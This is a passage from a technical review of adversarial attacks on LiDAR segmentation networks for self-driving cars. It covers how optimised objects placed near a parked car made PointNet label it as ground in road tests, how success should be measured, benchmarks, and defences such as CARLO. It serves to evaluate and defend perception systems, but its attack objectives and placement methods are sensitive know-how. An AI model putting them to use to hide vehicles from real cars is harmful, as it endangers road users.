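| C | 5.1, 5.1, 2 | 12.2 | 2 | 3 |

Maximising the sum would select layout A, which changes only one label. Zhu and colleagues instead minimise

L_seg = −Σ min(0, s_target − s_other)

where s_target is a point's score for the desired label and s_other is its highest score for any other label. A point contributes nothing once it has the desired label. Until then, it contributes the amount by which that label trails. Layout A has a loss of 1 + 1 = 2 and layout B a loss of zero, so the search prefers B.

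The loss only approximates the number of changed labels. Layout C changes two labels and layout A changes one, yet C has the higher loss because its third point is far from changing. The loss also doesn't reward a safe margin. A point with a ground score of 5.1 counts as fully converted, although a small change in the next scan could switch its label back to vehicle.

### Making the scene resemble another scene

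Zhu and colleagues found that this loss gave too little guidance when the same locations had to work in many scans. They added a second loss, called semantic misleading, to make the network's overall representation of the scene resemble that of reference scans chosen by the attacker. They use reference scans without vehicles to hide a car, and scans with a lot of vegetation in front of the sensor to change the road's label.

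With P′ for the attacked scan and R_m for the reference scans, the loss is

L_sem = min ‖F(P′) − F(R_m)‖

where F extracts features that describe the whole scan and the minimum selects the most similar reference. In the white-box attack, F is one of the network's own layers. This suits PointNet particularly well, because its summary affects every label.

A black-box attacker cannot read that layer, so Zhu and colleagues use the coordinates of the 100 most salient points instead. They find these points by shifting points slightly and measuring how the loss changes. They then measure the distance from each of the 100 points to the nearest salient point in the reference scan and use the largest distance as the loss. If 99 points are within 1 metre of a match and the last is 8 metres away, the loss is 8, and moving the other 99 closer would not lower it.

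The black-box version searches with differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate solutions (180 here) and creates new ones from the differences between them. Zhu and colleagues don't report the total number of queries. The segmentation loss requires the network's score for every class, so an attacker who sees only the final labels could not use it as written.

### Blocked objects and misplaced ones

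An object behind a wall returns no points. To keep the search away from such locations, Zhu and colleagues look along the narrow cone from the sensor to each cluster and add the penalty

L_occ = 10,000 · max(d_far − d_near, 0)

where d_far is the distance to the cluster's farthest point and d_near the distance to the nearest original point in the cone. If the cluster extends to 12.3 metres and an original point lies at 12.0 metres, the penalty is 3,000. If everything else in the cone is at least 20 metres away, it is zero. Separate limits keep the clusters from floating too high or sinking underground.

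The penalty stops the scene from hiding the clusters, but the search does not remove the original points that a real board would hide. A success rate measured on the road includes only the points that remain visible.

A person also can't place an object exactly where the search puts it. The complete objective therefore includes a penalty on the gradient:

L = L_t + 0.1 · ‖∇L_t‖, with L_t = L_seg + 0.1 · L_sem + L_occ

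The published formula adds the gradient itself, but the gradient is a vector, so the penalty is presumably its length. Suppose one location has a loss of 0.2 that rises by 5 per metre, and another has a loss of 0.4 that rises by 0.5 per metre. With the penalty, the totals are 0.7 and 0.45, so the search selects the second. If the object ends up 20 centimetres away in the worst direction, the losses become about 1.2 and 0.5.

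The penalty works less well at a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero whether the minimum is narrow or wide, but a placement error is tolerable only if the minimum is wide. Zhu and colleagues did not test the attack without this penalty, so their results do not show how much it helps.

### Results on recorded scans

For the digital tests, Zhu and colleagues chose 20 scenes for each goal from SemanticKITTI's sequence 10, a sequence they had not used for training. Each scene had five consecutive scans, and the black-box attack added five clusters. After the search, they put 100 new random clusters at each location in turn and averaged the results. The success rate is the share of target points that received the label the attacker wanted.

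| Network | Car labelled as ground | Road labelled as vegetation |
|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 82% | 78% |
| SqueezeSeg | 77% | 66% |
| Cylinder3D | 72% | 63% |
| PointNet++ | 69% | 60% |
| PointASNL | 62% | 58% |

The attack works across several input formats, since SqueezeSeg takes range images and PointASNL is a point-based network that combines nearby and distant information. PointNet is the most vulnerable, as it was when Mahima and colleagues tested shifted duplicates.

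The networks did not all do the same task, though. For PointNet and PointNet++, Zhu and colleagues merged the labels into seven classes and cut each scan into blocks of 15 by 15 metres. For the other three networks, they used the official preprocessing. The blocks also limit the effect of an added point. In PointNet, it can affect the results for any point in the same block, but not for points in other blocks.

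It is also unclear which points the success rate covers. The overview of the method includes the added clusters among the points that should get the wrong label, but the later definition for hiding a vehicle includes only the points on the car. For a distant car with 100 points, 50 added points would make up a third of the total. Zhu and colleagues also do not report how many target points had the wrong label before the attack.

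Random placement had only a small effect on the labels, and leaving out semantic misleading made the attack weaker. Both results appear only as curves in a graph, without exact numbers. Adding more objects made the attack more successful: the network mislabeled more than half of a car's points with two objects and about 80% with five. White-box attacks did only slightly better than black-box ones, so hiding the network's weights would offer little protection from an attacker who can query it.

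The attack became much weaker when the same locations had to work across more scans. With PointNet, the success rate for hiding cars was 83% over 5 consecutive scans, 73% over 10, 63% over 20 and 55% over 30 (about three seconds). For changing the road's label, it fell from 78% to 36%. The 83% appears to come from the same setting as the 82% in the table. Zhu and colleagues write that 55% lets an attacker hide the car constantly, but an average of 45% of its points were still not labeled as ground, which could be enough for later software to notice an obstacle.

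Placement errors also reduced the success rate. Moving each cluster 10 centimetres in a random direction reduced the rate for cars from 83% to 77%, and moving it 30 centimetres reduced the rate to 61%. For the road, a 30-centimetre move reduced the rate from 78% to 50%. In Zhu and colleagues' companion study on detectors, errors of up to 40 centimetres made almost no difference, but that study placed objects only in the space just above the car, where nearby positions tend to have similar effects.

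### Driving towards a parked car

For the road tests, Zhu and colleagues mounted the Ouster sensor on a car, 1.8 metres above the ground, and attacked PointNet. They ran the black-box search on scans of the site and then put three pieces of cardboard, each up to 30 centimetres in size, on poster stands. The sensor car approached a parked black car from 20 metres away to 5 metres.

| Test | Scans | Car's points labelled as ground | Scans beyond 10 m with the car completely hidden |
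|---|---|---|---|
| Straight approach | 70 | 97.7% | 44 of 47 |
| Approach from several directions | 210 | 96.0% | 133 of 143 |
| Objects moved by up to 30 cm | 69 | 96.0% | 41 of 46 |
| Two road signs and a billboard instead of cardboard | 65 | 95.8% | 43 of 44 |
| Another car passing | 76 | 72.3% | not reported |

Zhu and colleagues' counts for the straight approach are inconsistent. They report that the car was completely hidden in 54 of the 70 scans, but their counts by distance, 44 beyond 10 metres and 12 at closer range, total 56. The share of scans with the car completely hidden is therefore either 77% or 80%. Both figures are well below the 97.7%, which is an average over points. At less than 10 metres, where a mistake leaves the least time to brake, the car was completely hidden in only 12 of 23 scans.

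Another detail suggests that PointNet did not receive every point on the car. Zhu and colleagues report that 5 to 10 points kept the vehicle label in each of the 16 scans where the car was not completely hidden. Since the average over 70 scans is 97.7%, those points must have made up about 10% of the car in these 16 scans, so the car had only 50 to 100 points. A fully visible car 6 metres from a 64-beam sensor can return about 2,000. Preprocessing may have kept only a sample of the points, which would also have removed some of the added points. A reader can't check this without the number of target points in each scan.

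The vehicle's speed barely affected the success rate. Between 5 and 25 miles per hour, the rate stayed between 96% and 99% for hiding the car, and at 71% or 72% for making the network label the road as vegetation. But if the approach was also 15 metres long, a car at 25 miles per hour covered it in 1.3 seconds, and a sensor turning ten times a second recorded only about 13 scans per run.

The passing car had the largest effect of any change in the table. A plausible explanation is that the attack is designed to make PointNet's summary of the scene resemble that of a scene without vehicles, while a passing car adds many points that look like a vehicle. The companion study found that a passing car had almost no effect on an attack against PIXOR. Its explanation is that PIXOR relies on the outline of the target car, which another car beside it does not change.

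### How far the result extends

The drives show that a few ordinary objects can change the labels of a real car in scans from a real sensor, at least for PointNet. All five tests in the table used the same parked car in the same car park, so they don't establish a general success rate. Zhu and colleagues show one other site for hiding a car and one for changing the road's label, mainly through example images. The abstract's figure of more than 90% in real-world driving therefore applies to one goal, one network and mostly one site, and doesn't cover the test with the passing car or the attack on the road.

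The drives also had no control. Zhu and colleagues show that PointNet recognised the parked cars before the attack, but do not report a success rate for a drive past three randomly placed boards. A controlled drive would have been worth the small extra effort, because results on SemanticKITTI are evidently a poor guide to what happened in the car park. The comparison on that dataset suggests that random placement would do little, but the dataset also suggested that 30 centimetres of placement error would cause a drop of 22 percentage points, and the drop on the road was less than two.

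PointNet's training may also have influenced the result. Zhu and colleagues trained their networks on SemanticKITTI and on their own scans of three car parks and two campus roads, but do not say whether these included the test sites. Training on the test sites should have made the network better at recognising those scenes, which would make the attack more impressive. Without that training, some of the errors might come from the unfamiliar place instead of the objects.

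The study tested other networks only digitally. The attack mislabelled 72% of the car points on Cylinder3D, which ranked among the top two networks on SemanticKITTI at the time. Stronger networks were therefore not immune in 2021, but that digital result cannot show how a 2026 network would respond to a real board on a stand. Zhu and colleagues did not measure transfer between segmentation networks, but they expect it to be poor and therefore suggest majority voting as a defence.

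Mislabelled points can also make a detector miss a whole vehicle if it segments the scan first, as Baidu's Apollo does. In digital tests on ten KITTI scenes with five added clusters, the attack hid 77% of vehicles from Apollo and 87% from Frustum-PointNet, which uses a camera image to decide where to search the point cloud.

### Standardised tests and later experiments

Physical tests are hard to compare because researchers use different sensors, objects, positions and measures of success. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common procedure for object attacks on detectors. The procedure fixes the object's starting shape and position, and calculates where the sensor's rays hit the object. The researcher optimises the object on one set of scans and tests it on another, then moves it into a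 driving simulator. The success rate is the relative drop in the detector's precision, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as 25%.

Cheng and colleagues' most useful control is a plain sphere on the car's roof. When they tested objects optimised on KITTI on scans from the CARLA simulator, the sphere did about as well as the optimised objects against three of the five detectors. Against SECOND, the sphere reduced 3D precision by 47.0%, compared with 46.1% for the better of the two optimised objects. On KITTI, that object had clearly beaten the sphere, with a drop of 17.5% against 9.6%. Without the sphere, a reader could have credited the optimisation with an effect that came from putting any large object on the roof. Segmentation tests need the same kind of control, which would mean putting the same boards in unoptimised places.

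Cheng and colleagues 3D-printed one object and tried it on a small car in front of a real LiDAR, but they left real-world tests out of the formal procedure because of the cost and complexity. They also set the intensity of every point to zero to isolate the effect of shape. Someone testing segmentation networks could not simply copy that choice, because a network that uses intensity might fail on such scans even without an attack. The five detectors date from 2018 to 2021, so the benchmark gives little evidence about newer ones.

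Other physical experiments since 2021 have focused on detectors. Chen and colleagues printed objects that fit within a 20-centimetre cube, placed one beside a bicycle and fed the scans to a detector. *OBJVanish* (2025) generates objects from text descriptions and includes a real-world test against the detector SAFDNet. *A New Adversarial Perspective for LiDAR-Based 3D Object Detection* uses recorded LiDAR scans of water mist and smoke, which return points but have no fixed surface.

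Zhu and colleagues' road tests on segmentation appear to have had no follow-up. The same researchers presented the attack again in a short 2022 demonstration paper, with the same sensor and goals but no new measurements. Two of them, Zhu and Miao, later contributed to *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). That paper still cites the 2021 study as its example of an object attack on segmentation, and tests its defence only with detectors.

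## Measuring how much the added points damage segmentation

Across 70 scans from Zhu and colleagues' straight drive, PointNet labelled 97.7% of the parked car's points as ground, but it missed the whole car in only about 80% of the scans. The result therefore depends on the points counted, the averaging method and the comparison used.

### Leaving the added points out

The usual measure is the robustness score, the mean IoU under attack divided by the mean IoU on the clean scan. A score of 1 means no net damage, and 0.8 means the network lost a fifth of its mean IoU. The toy scan from the beginning scores about 0.67 on its original points, but 0.80 if the tester includes the 5 added points with "car" as their true label.

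Including the added points can also make an attack look more damaging than it is. Suppose a network correctly labels 900 of a scan's 1,000 original points. After an attacker adds 100 points, the network correctly labels 880 of the original points, and all 100 added points count as wrong. Accuracy falls from 90% to 88% on the original points, but to 80% if the added points are included.

| | Clean scan | Attacked, original points only | Attacked, all points |
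|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 900 | 880 | 880 |
| Points counted | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy relative to the clean scan | 1 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

Accuracy falls by 0.10 when the score includes the added points and by 0.02 when it does not, so most of the apparent damage comes from the added points, which have no true label in the scene. If the network had given all 100 added points the label the tester entered for them, accuracy over all points would have been 980 / 1,100, or 0.89, which is higher than the 0.88 accuracy on the original points after the attack.

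Mahima and colleagues noticed this problem and introduced a corrected score, the robustness impact score. The network still processes the whole attacked scan, but the tester deletes its predictions for the added points before scoring. They call the result accuracy, while the ordinary score uses mean IoU, so anyone who adopts the correction should say which measure they used. With the corrected score, they found that added points do change the labels of original points, but removing scattered points hardly affected the labels of the remaining points in four of their six networks.

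Even when only the original points are counted, the total number of correct labels can hide some of the changes. A fall from 900 to 880 could mean that 20 labels became wrong, or that 60 became wrong and 40 became right. A tester already has the clean and attacked labels of every original point, so they can report how many became wrong and how many became right without further tests.

Testers also need a rule for scoring original points that the added points hide. Suppose the added points hide 30 of the 1,000 original points, and the network labels 860 of the other 970 correctly. Accuracy is 0.89 if the hidden points are left out and 0.86 if they count as errors. Mahima and colleagues count missing points as errors in their removal tests, since a car whose points have all disappeared would otherwise not affect the score. To measure how the added points change labels, it is better to score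 the same 970 points on the clean and attacked scans and report the 30 hidden points separately.

A ratio also doesn't show how good the network was to begin with. *Robo3D* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested 22 segmentation networks and variants on SemanticKITTI scans with simulated bad weather and sensor faults. Under one of these faults, SqueezeSeg's mean IoU fell from 31.6% to 21.7%, while that of WaffleIron, a newer point-based network, fell from 66.0% to 22.5%. The two networks ended up with similar scores, even though SqueezeSeg kept 68% of its mean IoU and WaffleIron kept only 34%. A report should therefore give the clean and attacked scores as well as the ratio.

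### When an average hides a car

Suppose a test set contains 5,000 car points. The network labels 4,800 of them correctly and mislabels 100 other points as car, so the IoU for cars is 4,800 / 5,100, or 0.94. An attack then makes the network label all 300 points of one car as road. The IoU for cars falls to 0.88, but the mean over 19 classes falls by only about 0.003. If the clean mean IoU was 0.60, the robustness score is still above 0.99, although the network now misses one car entirely.

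The same thing happened in the ATLAS benchmark for detectors. PTT, a detector that uses 32 scans, had a mean average precision (the standard score for detectors) of 74.9 on clean data. Zhang and colleagues found that it still scored 74.9 in one of the hardest point-adding tests, even though it reported the phantom vehicle in half of the cases. Mean average precision also covers all the real objects, so one extra box per scan barely affects it.

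When the attacker wants to hide a particular car or relabel a particular stretch of road, the attack success rate on the target points is the better measure. *On Adversarial Robustness of Point Cloud Semantic Segmentation* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls this the point success rate and defines it as the share of target points that receive the attacker's label. The paper also reports accuracy on all the other points, which shows whether the attack changes one object or damages the whole scene. Its attacks change existing points, mostly their colours, but both measures work just as well for attacks that add points. For an untargeted attack, mean IoU on the original points is still the better choice, preferably reported with the scores for each class.

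A success rate should be calculated only over the points that the network labeled correctly before the attack. Suppose a car has 200 points, and the network labels 20 of them as road before the attack and 150 afterwards, including the same 20. The raw success rate is 75%, but the attack changed 130 of 180 correct labels, or 72%. The difference is larger for distant cars, because they have fewer points and networks make more mistakes on them.

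The way of averaging can matter far more. Suppose a scene has ten cars, one nearby with 2,000 points and nine distant ones with 50 points each. An attack changes the labels of 10% of the near car's points and all of the distant cars' points. The success rate is 91% when averaged over cars and 27% when averaged over points. Both figures are correct, but the first is more likely to alarm a reader.

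When an attack aims to hide an object, the tester also has to decide how many points must keep the correct label for the attack to count as a failure. Zhu and colleagues called a car completely hidden only if none of its points kept the vehicle label. But the software that uses the labels may miss a car even when a few points keep that label. Apollo, for example, discards any candidate obstacle with fewer than three points, so it would still miss a car with two correctly labeled points.

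It is also useful to report how much accuracy varies between scenes. One of Xu and colleagues' attacks, which limited how far each colour could change, reduced the average accuracy of ResGCN-28, a graph-based network, from 86% to 42%. Accuracy fell to zero in the easiest scene to attack but was still 99.85% in the hardest. The average alone might lead a reader to think that the network mislabels about half of every scene.

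### Six networks under the same attack

Mahima and colleagues' study is the broadest published comparison of segmentation networks under point-adding attacks. They applied the duplicate-and-shift attack described earlier to 500 scans, about 12% of SemanticKITTI's validation set. They tested the five networks already mentioned and PolarNet, which divides the bird's-eye view into a grid by angle and distance from the sensor.

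The injection ratio ranged from 0.01 to 0.09, most likely 1% to 9% of the scan, and the distance the copies could move ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, with no clear unit. The last column gives the lowest score from an attack computed on one of the other five networks, with that network in brackets.

| Network | Ratio 0.01, distance 0.1 | Ratio 0.09, distance 0.1 | Ratio 0.09, distance 0.9 | Strongest transferred attack |
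|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 0.799 | 0.809 | 0.404 | 0.979 (Cylinder3D) |
| PointNet++ | 0.985 | 0.936 | 0.806 | 0.943 (PointNet) |
| MinkUnet | 0.986 | 0.919 | 0.916 | 0.828 (PointNet++) |
| Cylinder3D | 0.915 | 0.727 | 0.591 | 0.502 (PolarNet) |
| PolarNet | 0.977 | 0.893 | 0.708 | 0.714 (PointNet) |
| SPVCNN | 0.994 | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.840 (PointNet++) |

PointNet is the most vulnerable network when there are few copies. At ratios of 0.05 and above, Cylinder3D does worse, as long as the copies stay close to their starting points. When they can move farther, PointNet is again the weakest by a wide margin.

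Mahima and colleagues conclude that the distance matters more than the number of copies. This holds on average, and clearly for PointNet, PointNet++ and PolarNet. The other three networks' scores fell more between the smallest and largest ratios than between the smallest and largest distances. SPVCNN's score fell from 0.994 to 0.899 as the ratio grew, but was the same at the largest distance as at the smallest. Testers could therefore rank the networks differently depending on whether they vary only the ratio or only the distance.

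The tables use the name of the ordinary robustness score, so their scores probably include the added points. This could account for a large part of the damage. A network could label every original point correctly before and after the attack but mislabel half of the copies. If the copies equal 9% of the scan and the errors are spread evenly over the classes, the IoU for each class would fall to 1.045 / 1.135, or 0.92. MinkUnet's score at that ratio is 0.919. The corrected score showed that the real attack did change the labels of some original points, but Mahima and colleagues present that comparison only as a graph. A reader cannot tell from the table alone whether MinkUnet mislabelled many original points or almost none.

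### Results by class

For 15 of the 19 classes, Mahima and colleagues also compared the drop in IoU with the class's share of all points. The relation was close to linear for added and removed points, and common classes such as road lost little while rare ones lost more. Attacks that moved existing points, however, caused the largest drops in common classes and in ground classes such as road, pavement and terrain.

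Their explanation is that changing a few points makes little difference to a class with many. But if the scores include the added points, the IoU formula would produce the same pattern even if every original label stayed the same. Suppose a class has 1,000 original points, all labelled correctly, and the network wrongly assigns 200 added points to it. Its IoU falls to 1,000 / 1,200, or 0.83. For a class with 40,000 points, the same 200 errors reduce IoU only to 0.995. The result is therefore weak evidence that cyclists are easier to hide than roads. Repeating the comparison with only the original points would settle whether they are.

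### Attacks computed on another network

Transfer tests show what an attacker could do without access to the network under test. Mahima and colleagues computed added points on each of six networks and ran the other five on the resulting scans.

The paper names PolarNet and PointNet++ as the best source networks in its section on transfer, but PointNet and PolarNet in its discussion. The results for added points support the first pair. On MinkUnet, Cylinder3D and SPVCNN, the only targets tested with all three sources, the average score was 0.73 with points from either PointNet++ or PolarNet and 0.89 with points from PointNet. For moved points, PointNet was the strongest source against the same three networks, which may explain the pair named in the discussion.

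The results varied even more by target than by source. PointNet++ never fell below 0.94 under a transferred attack, while Cylinder3D fell to about 0.5 twice. PointNet scored above 1 with points from four of the five sources, and reached 1.15, a 15% increase in mean IoU, with points from PointNet++. Copies of points from rare classes could cause this increase if PointNet labels them correctly and the score includes them, which is another reason to leave added points out of the score.

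For MinkUnet, Cylinder3D and SPVCNN, the strongest transferred attack did more damage than any attack computed on the network itself, at any distance in the table. Cylinder3D's score was 0.502 with points from PolarNet, but never lower than 0.591 with points optimised against Cylinder3D. This should not happen if the white-box attack works well, because an attacker with full access could simply use PolarNet's points. The search must have missed better layouts, as one would expect if the gradient does not show which empty voxels are worth filling. (The comparison assumes that the same limit allowed the same movement in metres on every network, which a tester should check.)

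The white-box robustness scores for these three networks are therefore too high. A better estimate is the lowest score across all the attacks, whichever network they were computed on. This lowers Cylinder3D's score at the standard setting from 0.73 to 0.50.

*LiDAR-SHIELD* also reports an attack that falls short of what its limit allows. Its point-adding attack on the detector SECOND reduced precision on KITTI to 65% of the clean value when the 300 added points could move 0.5 metres, but only to 71% when they could move 0.7 metres. The larger limit includes every position allowed by the smaller one, so the best attack under the larger limit cannot be weaker. The paper suggests that larger movements carried the points away from the most influential places. A tester can avoid this shortfall by keeping the strongest result found under the current limit or any smaller one.

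The other example comes from its segmentation tests, where a gradient attack reduced the mean IoU of LENet from 64.7% to 38.3%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 19.5% with 1,000 queries and the same limit on how much each value in the range image could change. The gradient attack was probably weaker because of its settings. It took 40 steps, each a fortieth of the permitted change, so a value could reach the limit only if all 40 steps went in the same direction.

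### Random points as a control

The damage from an attack depends on both the presence of extra points and their positions. To separate these effects, the tester adds the same number of points at random and scores the result in the same way. Xu and colleagues made the equivalent comparison for colour changes. Random noise of the same overall size reduced PointNet++'s accuracy from 83% to 77%, while their strongest attack reduced it to 8%, so nearly all the damage came from optimising the changes.

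Mahima and colleagues report no scores for random points. The closest control for a duplicate-and-shift attack is to copy randomly chosen points and move them randomly within the attack's movement limit. A second control should place the points anywhere a sensor could record them, because the movement limit may matter more than the optimisation.

Kong and colleagues' results suggest that randomly displacing a small share of points can severely damage PolarNet's segmentation. They simulate crosstalk, in which a LiDAR picks up pulses from another vehicle's sensor and records false points, by moving randomly chosen points in SemanticKITTI scans by large distances. The share of points moved is set to 0.006, 0.008 or 0.01. These must be fractions rather than percentages, since 0.01% of a scan would be about ten points. Displacing roughly 600 to 1,000 points reduced PolarNet's mean IoU from 58.2%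 to 25.8%, or 44% of the clean value. In Mahima and colleagues' test, adding a similar number of carefully optimised copies left 98% of the clean value.

The two tests aren't identical. Crosstalk moves points from their original positions, although losing 1% of a scan at random should do little harm. Its formula also adds noise to the intensity, which could produce values that a real sensor never reports. Even so, the difference is so large that a score of 0.98 against nearby copies is very weak evidence of how well PolarNet handles points in open space.

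### Natural disturbances

Faults and bad weather are also useful as a control. If fog damages a network's segmentation as much as an attack does, the network has a general problem with stray points, and a defence aimed only at attackers would not address it.

The Robo3D collection has three levels of severity for each of eight disturbances: fog, wet ground, snow, motion blur, missing beams, crosstalk, incomplete echoes from dark vehicles, and a change to a sensor with fewer beams. None of them adds points to an otherwise complete scan. Crosstalk displaces existing points, and the fog simulation replaces the original return with a reflection from the fog when that reflection is stronger. Kong and colleagues give fog, snow and crosstalk points a label that the scoring ignores, so these results measure the damage to segmentation of the remaining original points. A tester who wants a purely additive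 version could keep the original points and add the displaced copies on empty rays.

Their resilience rate is the robustness score averaged over the three levels of severity. The table gives the mean IoU used to calculate it, before and after crosstalk, for five of the networks.

| Network | SemanticKITTI, clean | SemanticKITTI, crosstalk | nuScenes, clean | nuScenes, crosstalk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
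| MinkUNet-18 | 62.8% | 58.3% | 75.8% | 26.6% |
| Cylinder3D | 63.4% | 56.0% | 76.2% | 44.4% |
| PolarNet | 58.2% | 25.8% | 71.4% | 40.8% |
| CENet | 62.6% | 45.4% | 73.3% | 60.9% |
| GFNet | 63.0% | 17.1% | 76.8% | 66.8% |

The ranking of the five networks is almost reversed between SemanticKITTI and nuScenes. MinkUNet-18 drops from most robust to least, while GFNet, which combines several views of the scan, rises from last to first. Kong and colleagues also use heavier crosstalk on nuScenes, displacing 3% to 12% of the points, but that can't explain why GFNet did so much better there. The sensor, the training data or both must have changed how GFNet reacts to stray points.

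A robustness result from one dataset therefore depends on more than the network design. A test of a network for a particular car should use that car's sensor and the weights the car will run, and a study that compares designs needs at least two sensors. Fixing the number of added points in one run and their share of the scan in another would show which of them explains a difference between datasets.

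### Several scans and several drives

Mahima and colleagues' 500 scans all come from one drive, because SemanticKITTI's validation set is a single sequence. As with the 300 scans in the Adv-LiDAR test, results from neighbouring scans are not independent, so the 500 scans are weaker evidence than 500 scans from different places would be.

A tester can estimate the uncertainty by computing one score for each drive and measuring how much the scores vary, which requires more than one drive. SemanticKITTI's training sequences have labels and could supply more drives, but a network usually does better on scenes it was trained on. It is better to use a second dataset, or to leave some of those sequences out of training and test on them.

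A report should also give the longest unbroken run of scans in which the attack succeeds, because the success rate doesn't show how the successes are distributed. For example, an attack that hides a car in 18 of 30 consecutive scans has a success rate of 60%. If those 18 scans are scattered among the failures, tracking software that runs after segmentation may fill in the missing detections, but if they come in one block, the car is missing for 1.8 seconds.

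Testing one attacked scan among clean ones understates the effect on networks that combine scans. Zhang and colleagues show this for a detector that merges four scans, using an attack that removes points. The success rate was about 0.47 when only the newest scan was attacked and about 0.9 when all four were. It fell to about 0.15 when the newest scan was clean and the three older ones were still attacked. The newest scan evidently has more influence than the others, and a segmentation network that merges scans could have the same weakness.

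### What ATLAS tests and what it found

ATLAS, published in 2026, includes many of these controls for detectors. It contains twelve versions of 195 drives from Waymo's validation set, each drive about 20 seconds long, for a total of more than 460,000 scans. Six versions add a phantom vehicle, using one of three point budgets and fixing the phantom either to the moving car or to the road. The other six remove points from a sector between 10° and 60° wide. Attacks alternate with clean periods of 32 scans, and a ray-casting step removes points that a sensor could not have recorded.

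Zhang and colleagues tested nine detectors. The table shows attack success rates against six of them, for a phantom of 500 to 1,000 points fixed to the road and for removal in a 60° sector.

| Detector | Scans used | Clean precision | Success of adding | Success of removing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 0.32 | 0.77 |
| PHiM | 1 | 68.7 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| DSVT | 1 | 74.0 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
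| CenterPoint, four scans | 4 | 69.1 | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| MSF, eight scans | 8 | 74.4 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Among the nine detectors, those with better scores on clean data resisted removal attacks better but were more easily fooled by added points. Zhang and colleagues trace the weakness against added points to a common training method that pastes copied objects into scans. Detectors that ranked well against one type of attack tended to rank badly against the other, with an R² of 0.87.

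The number of scans a detector uses seems to explain much of this pattern, perhaps more than its quality does. Single-scan DSVT and the eight-scan version of MSF are almost equally good on clean data, but adding points succeeded in 37% of cases against DSVT and 54% against MSF. The success rate was 32% to 37% for all five single-scan detectors and 45% to 54% for all four that use several scans. Those four results are not independent, because MSF and PTT both start from the proposals of the four-scan CenterPoint. Among the single-scan detectors, those that perform better on clean data are only slightly more vulnerable.

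ATLAS is a simulation, and Zhang and colleagues leave checking its ranking with real spoofing equipment to future work. A more important limit here is that it tests only detection, which added points can affect very differently from segmentation. In Kong and colleagues' crosstalk tests, with the same type of sensor and the same severity, seven detectors kept between 90% and 99% of their precision on KITTI, while the segmentation networks kept between 27% and 93% of their mean IoU on SemanticKITTI. A few stray points seldom move a whole bounding box, but they can change the labels of individual points around them. The ATLAS results therefore don't establish whether better segmentation networks are more vulnerable to added points.

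### Tools and benchmarks for segmentation

Ready-made software shows the same division between the tasks. *LiDAR-SHIELD*, whose code is publicly available, can add points only when attacking detectors, and its segmentation attacks change the range image instead. It makes connecting a network easy. The network stays in its own software environment and, on request, returns its basic properties, its predictions and, in white-box attacks, its gradient.

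The comparison in *Efficient Model-Based Purification Against Adversarial Attacks for LiDAR Segmentation* showed that projection weakens attacks made in 3D, so changing the projected image directly is a sensible way to look for a network's worst errors. But this doesn't measure what an attacker who can only add points could achieve, and the tool's segmentation scores should not be used to estimate it. Adding a point-injection attack for segmentation looks feasible because the requests are the same for both tasks, but the model service would have to accept a point cloud and do the projection itself.

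Several other projects come close to a segmentation benchmark with realistic added points:

- *Real3D-Aug* (2022) inserts real objects into scans and works out which points they hide. It supports segmentation, but its purpose is to create more training data.
- *LiDARsim* (2020) includes 20,000 simulated scans with unfamiliar objects, such as animals on the road, to test whether a network can separate known objects from unknown ones. Nobody optimised the objects to cause errors.
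- Mahima and colleagues mention a test generator by Christian, Woodlief and Elbaum (2023) that adds, removes and transforms whole objects in scans for segmentation networks. It also makes no attempt to find the most harmful positions.

No published benchmark appears to combine segmentation labels, added points that obey the sensor's limits, and an attacker who chooses where those points go, all of which a tester would need. A lesser-known one may exist, but the newest attacks on segmentation do not use one. Bouras and colleagues, for example, list point injection among the known attacks on segmentation but generate entire range images instead.

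The parts for such a benchmark already exist. Zhang and colleagues have released the code that generates ATLAS, and Kong and colleagues have tested five segmentation networks and variants on Waymo scans, so at least some of the same recordings have labels. Kong and colleagues' Waymo collection contains 143,424 scans, made up of 24 versions of 5,976 different scans. Each version of ATLAS has about 38,000, so perhaps one scan in six would have segmentation labels. The tester could treat the original points within a few metres of each phantom as the target points, count how many of their labels change, and repeat the run with the same number of points placed at random.

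## Defending a segmentation network and testing the defence

Published defences reject added points that break physical rules, train the network to tolerate them, clean the input, or combine many predictions so that a few points cannot change the result. Researchers have tested nearly all of them on object detectors, on single objects, or against attacks that move points rather than add them. A tester therefore has to judge their value for segmentation largely from the assumptions about the attacker that each one depends on.

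### CARLO: looking behind a detected car

Sun and colleagues built CARLO, a check that runs after an object detector and rejects detected cars that violate occlusion. It assumes that an attacker can spoof at most 200 points, far fewer than a LiDAR records from a real car close in front. A real car blocks nearly all the rays that reach its outline, whereas most rays pass through a sparse phantom car and hit the road or buildings behind it.

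CARLO measures this in two ways. Laser penetration detection takes all the points in the wedge of space that runs from the sensor through the detected box and beyond, and computes

g = points behind the box / all points in the wedge

Suppose 2,000 rays in the wedge give one return each. If an attacker spoofs 60 of them and the rest pass through, g is 0.97. With 200 spoofed points, g is still 0.90, while for a real car it should be close to zero. With 1,500, g would drop to 0.25, and Sun and colleagues expect their defences to stop working at roughly that number.

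Free-space detection divides the box into cubes 25 centimetres wide and computes the share of cubes that a laser ray crossed before it reflected. That share is small for a real car because the bodywork blocks rays from the interior. This second measure separated real cars from phantoms cleanly but took about 100 milliseconds per car. The first took 5 milliseconds, but ground points made its results less clear. CARLO uses the first measure for clear cases and the second for doubtful ones, averaging 8.5 milliseconds per car.

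CARLO reduced the mean success rate of Sun and colleagues' own spoofing attack from about 80% to 5.5%. At most 0.5% of the cars it rejected were real, and all of those were at least 40 metres away.

The researchers also tried an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. The attacker can do little about the free space itself, so the attack tries to make the detector predict a smaller box, which would contain less of it. It minimises

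L + λ · V

where L is the loss that makes the detector report a car, V is the volume of the predicted box and λ sets the balance. The attack failed, but it could only rotate a fixed pattern around the sensor and change its distance. Sun and colleagues themselves give this as the reason why the box hardly shrank. An attacker who moved each point separately would have more control over the box, so the result is weak evidence that CARLO withstands adaptive attacks in general.

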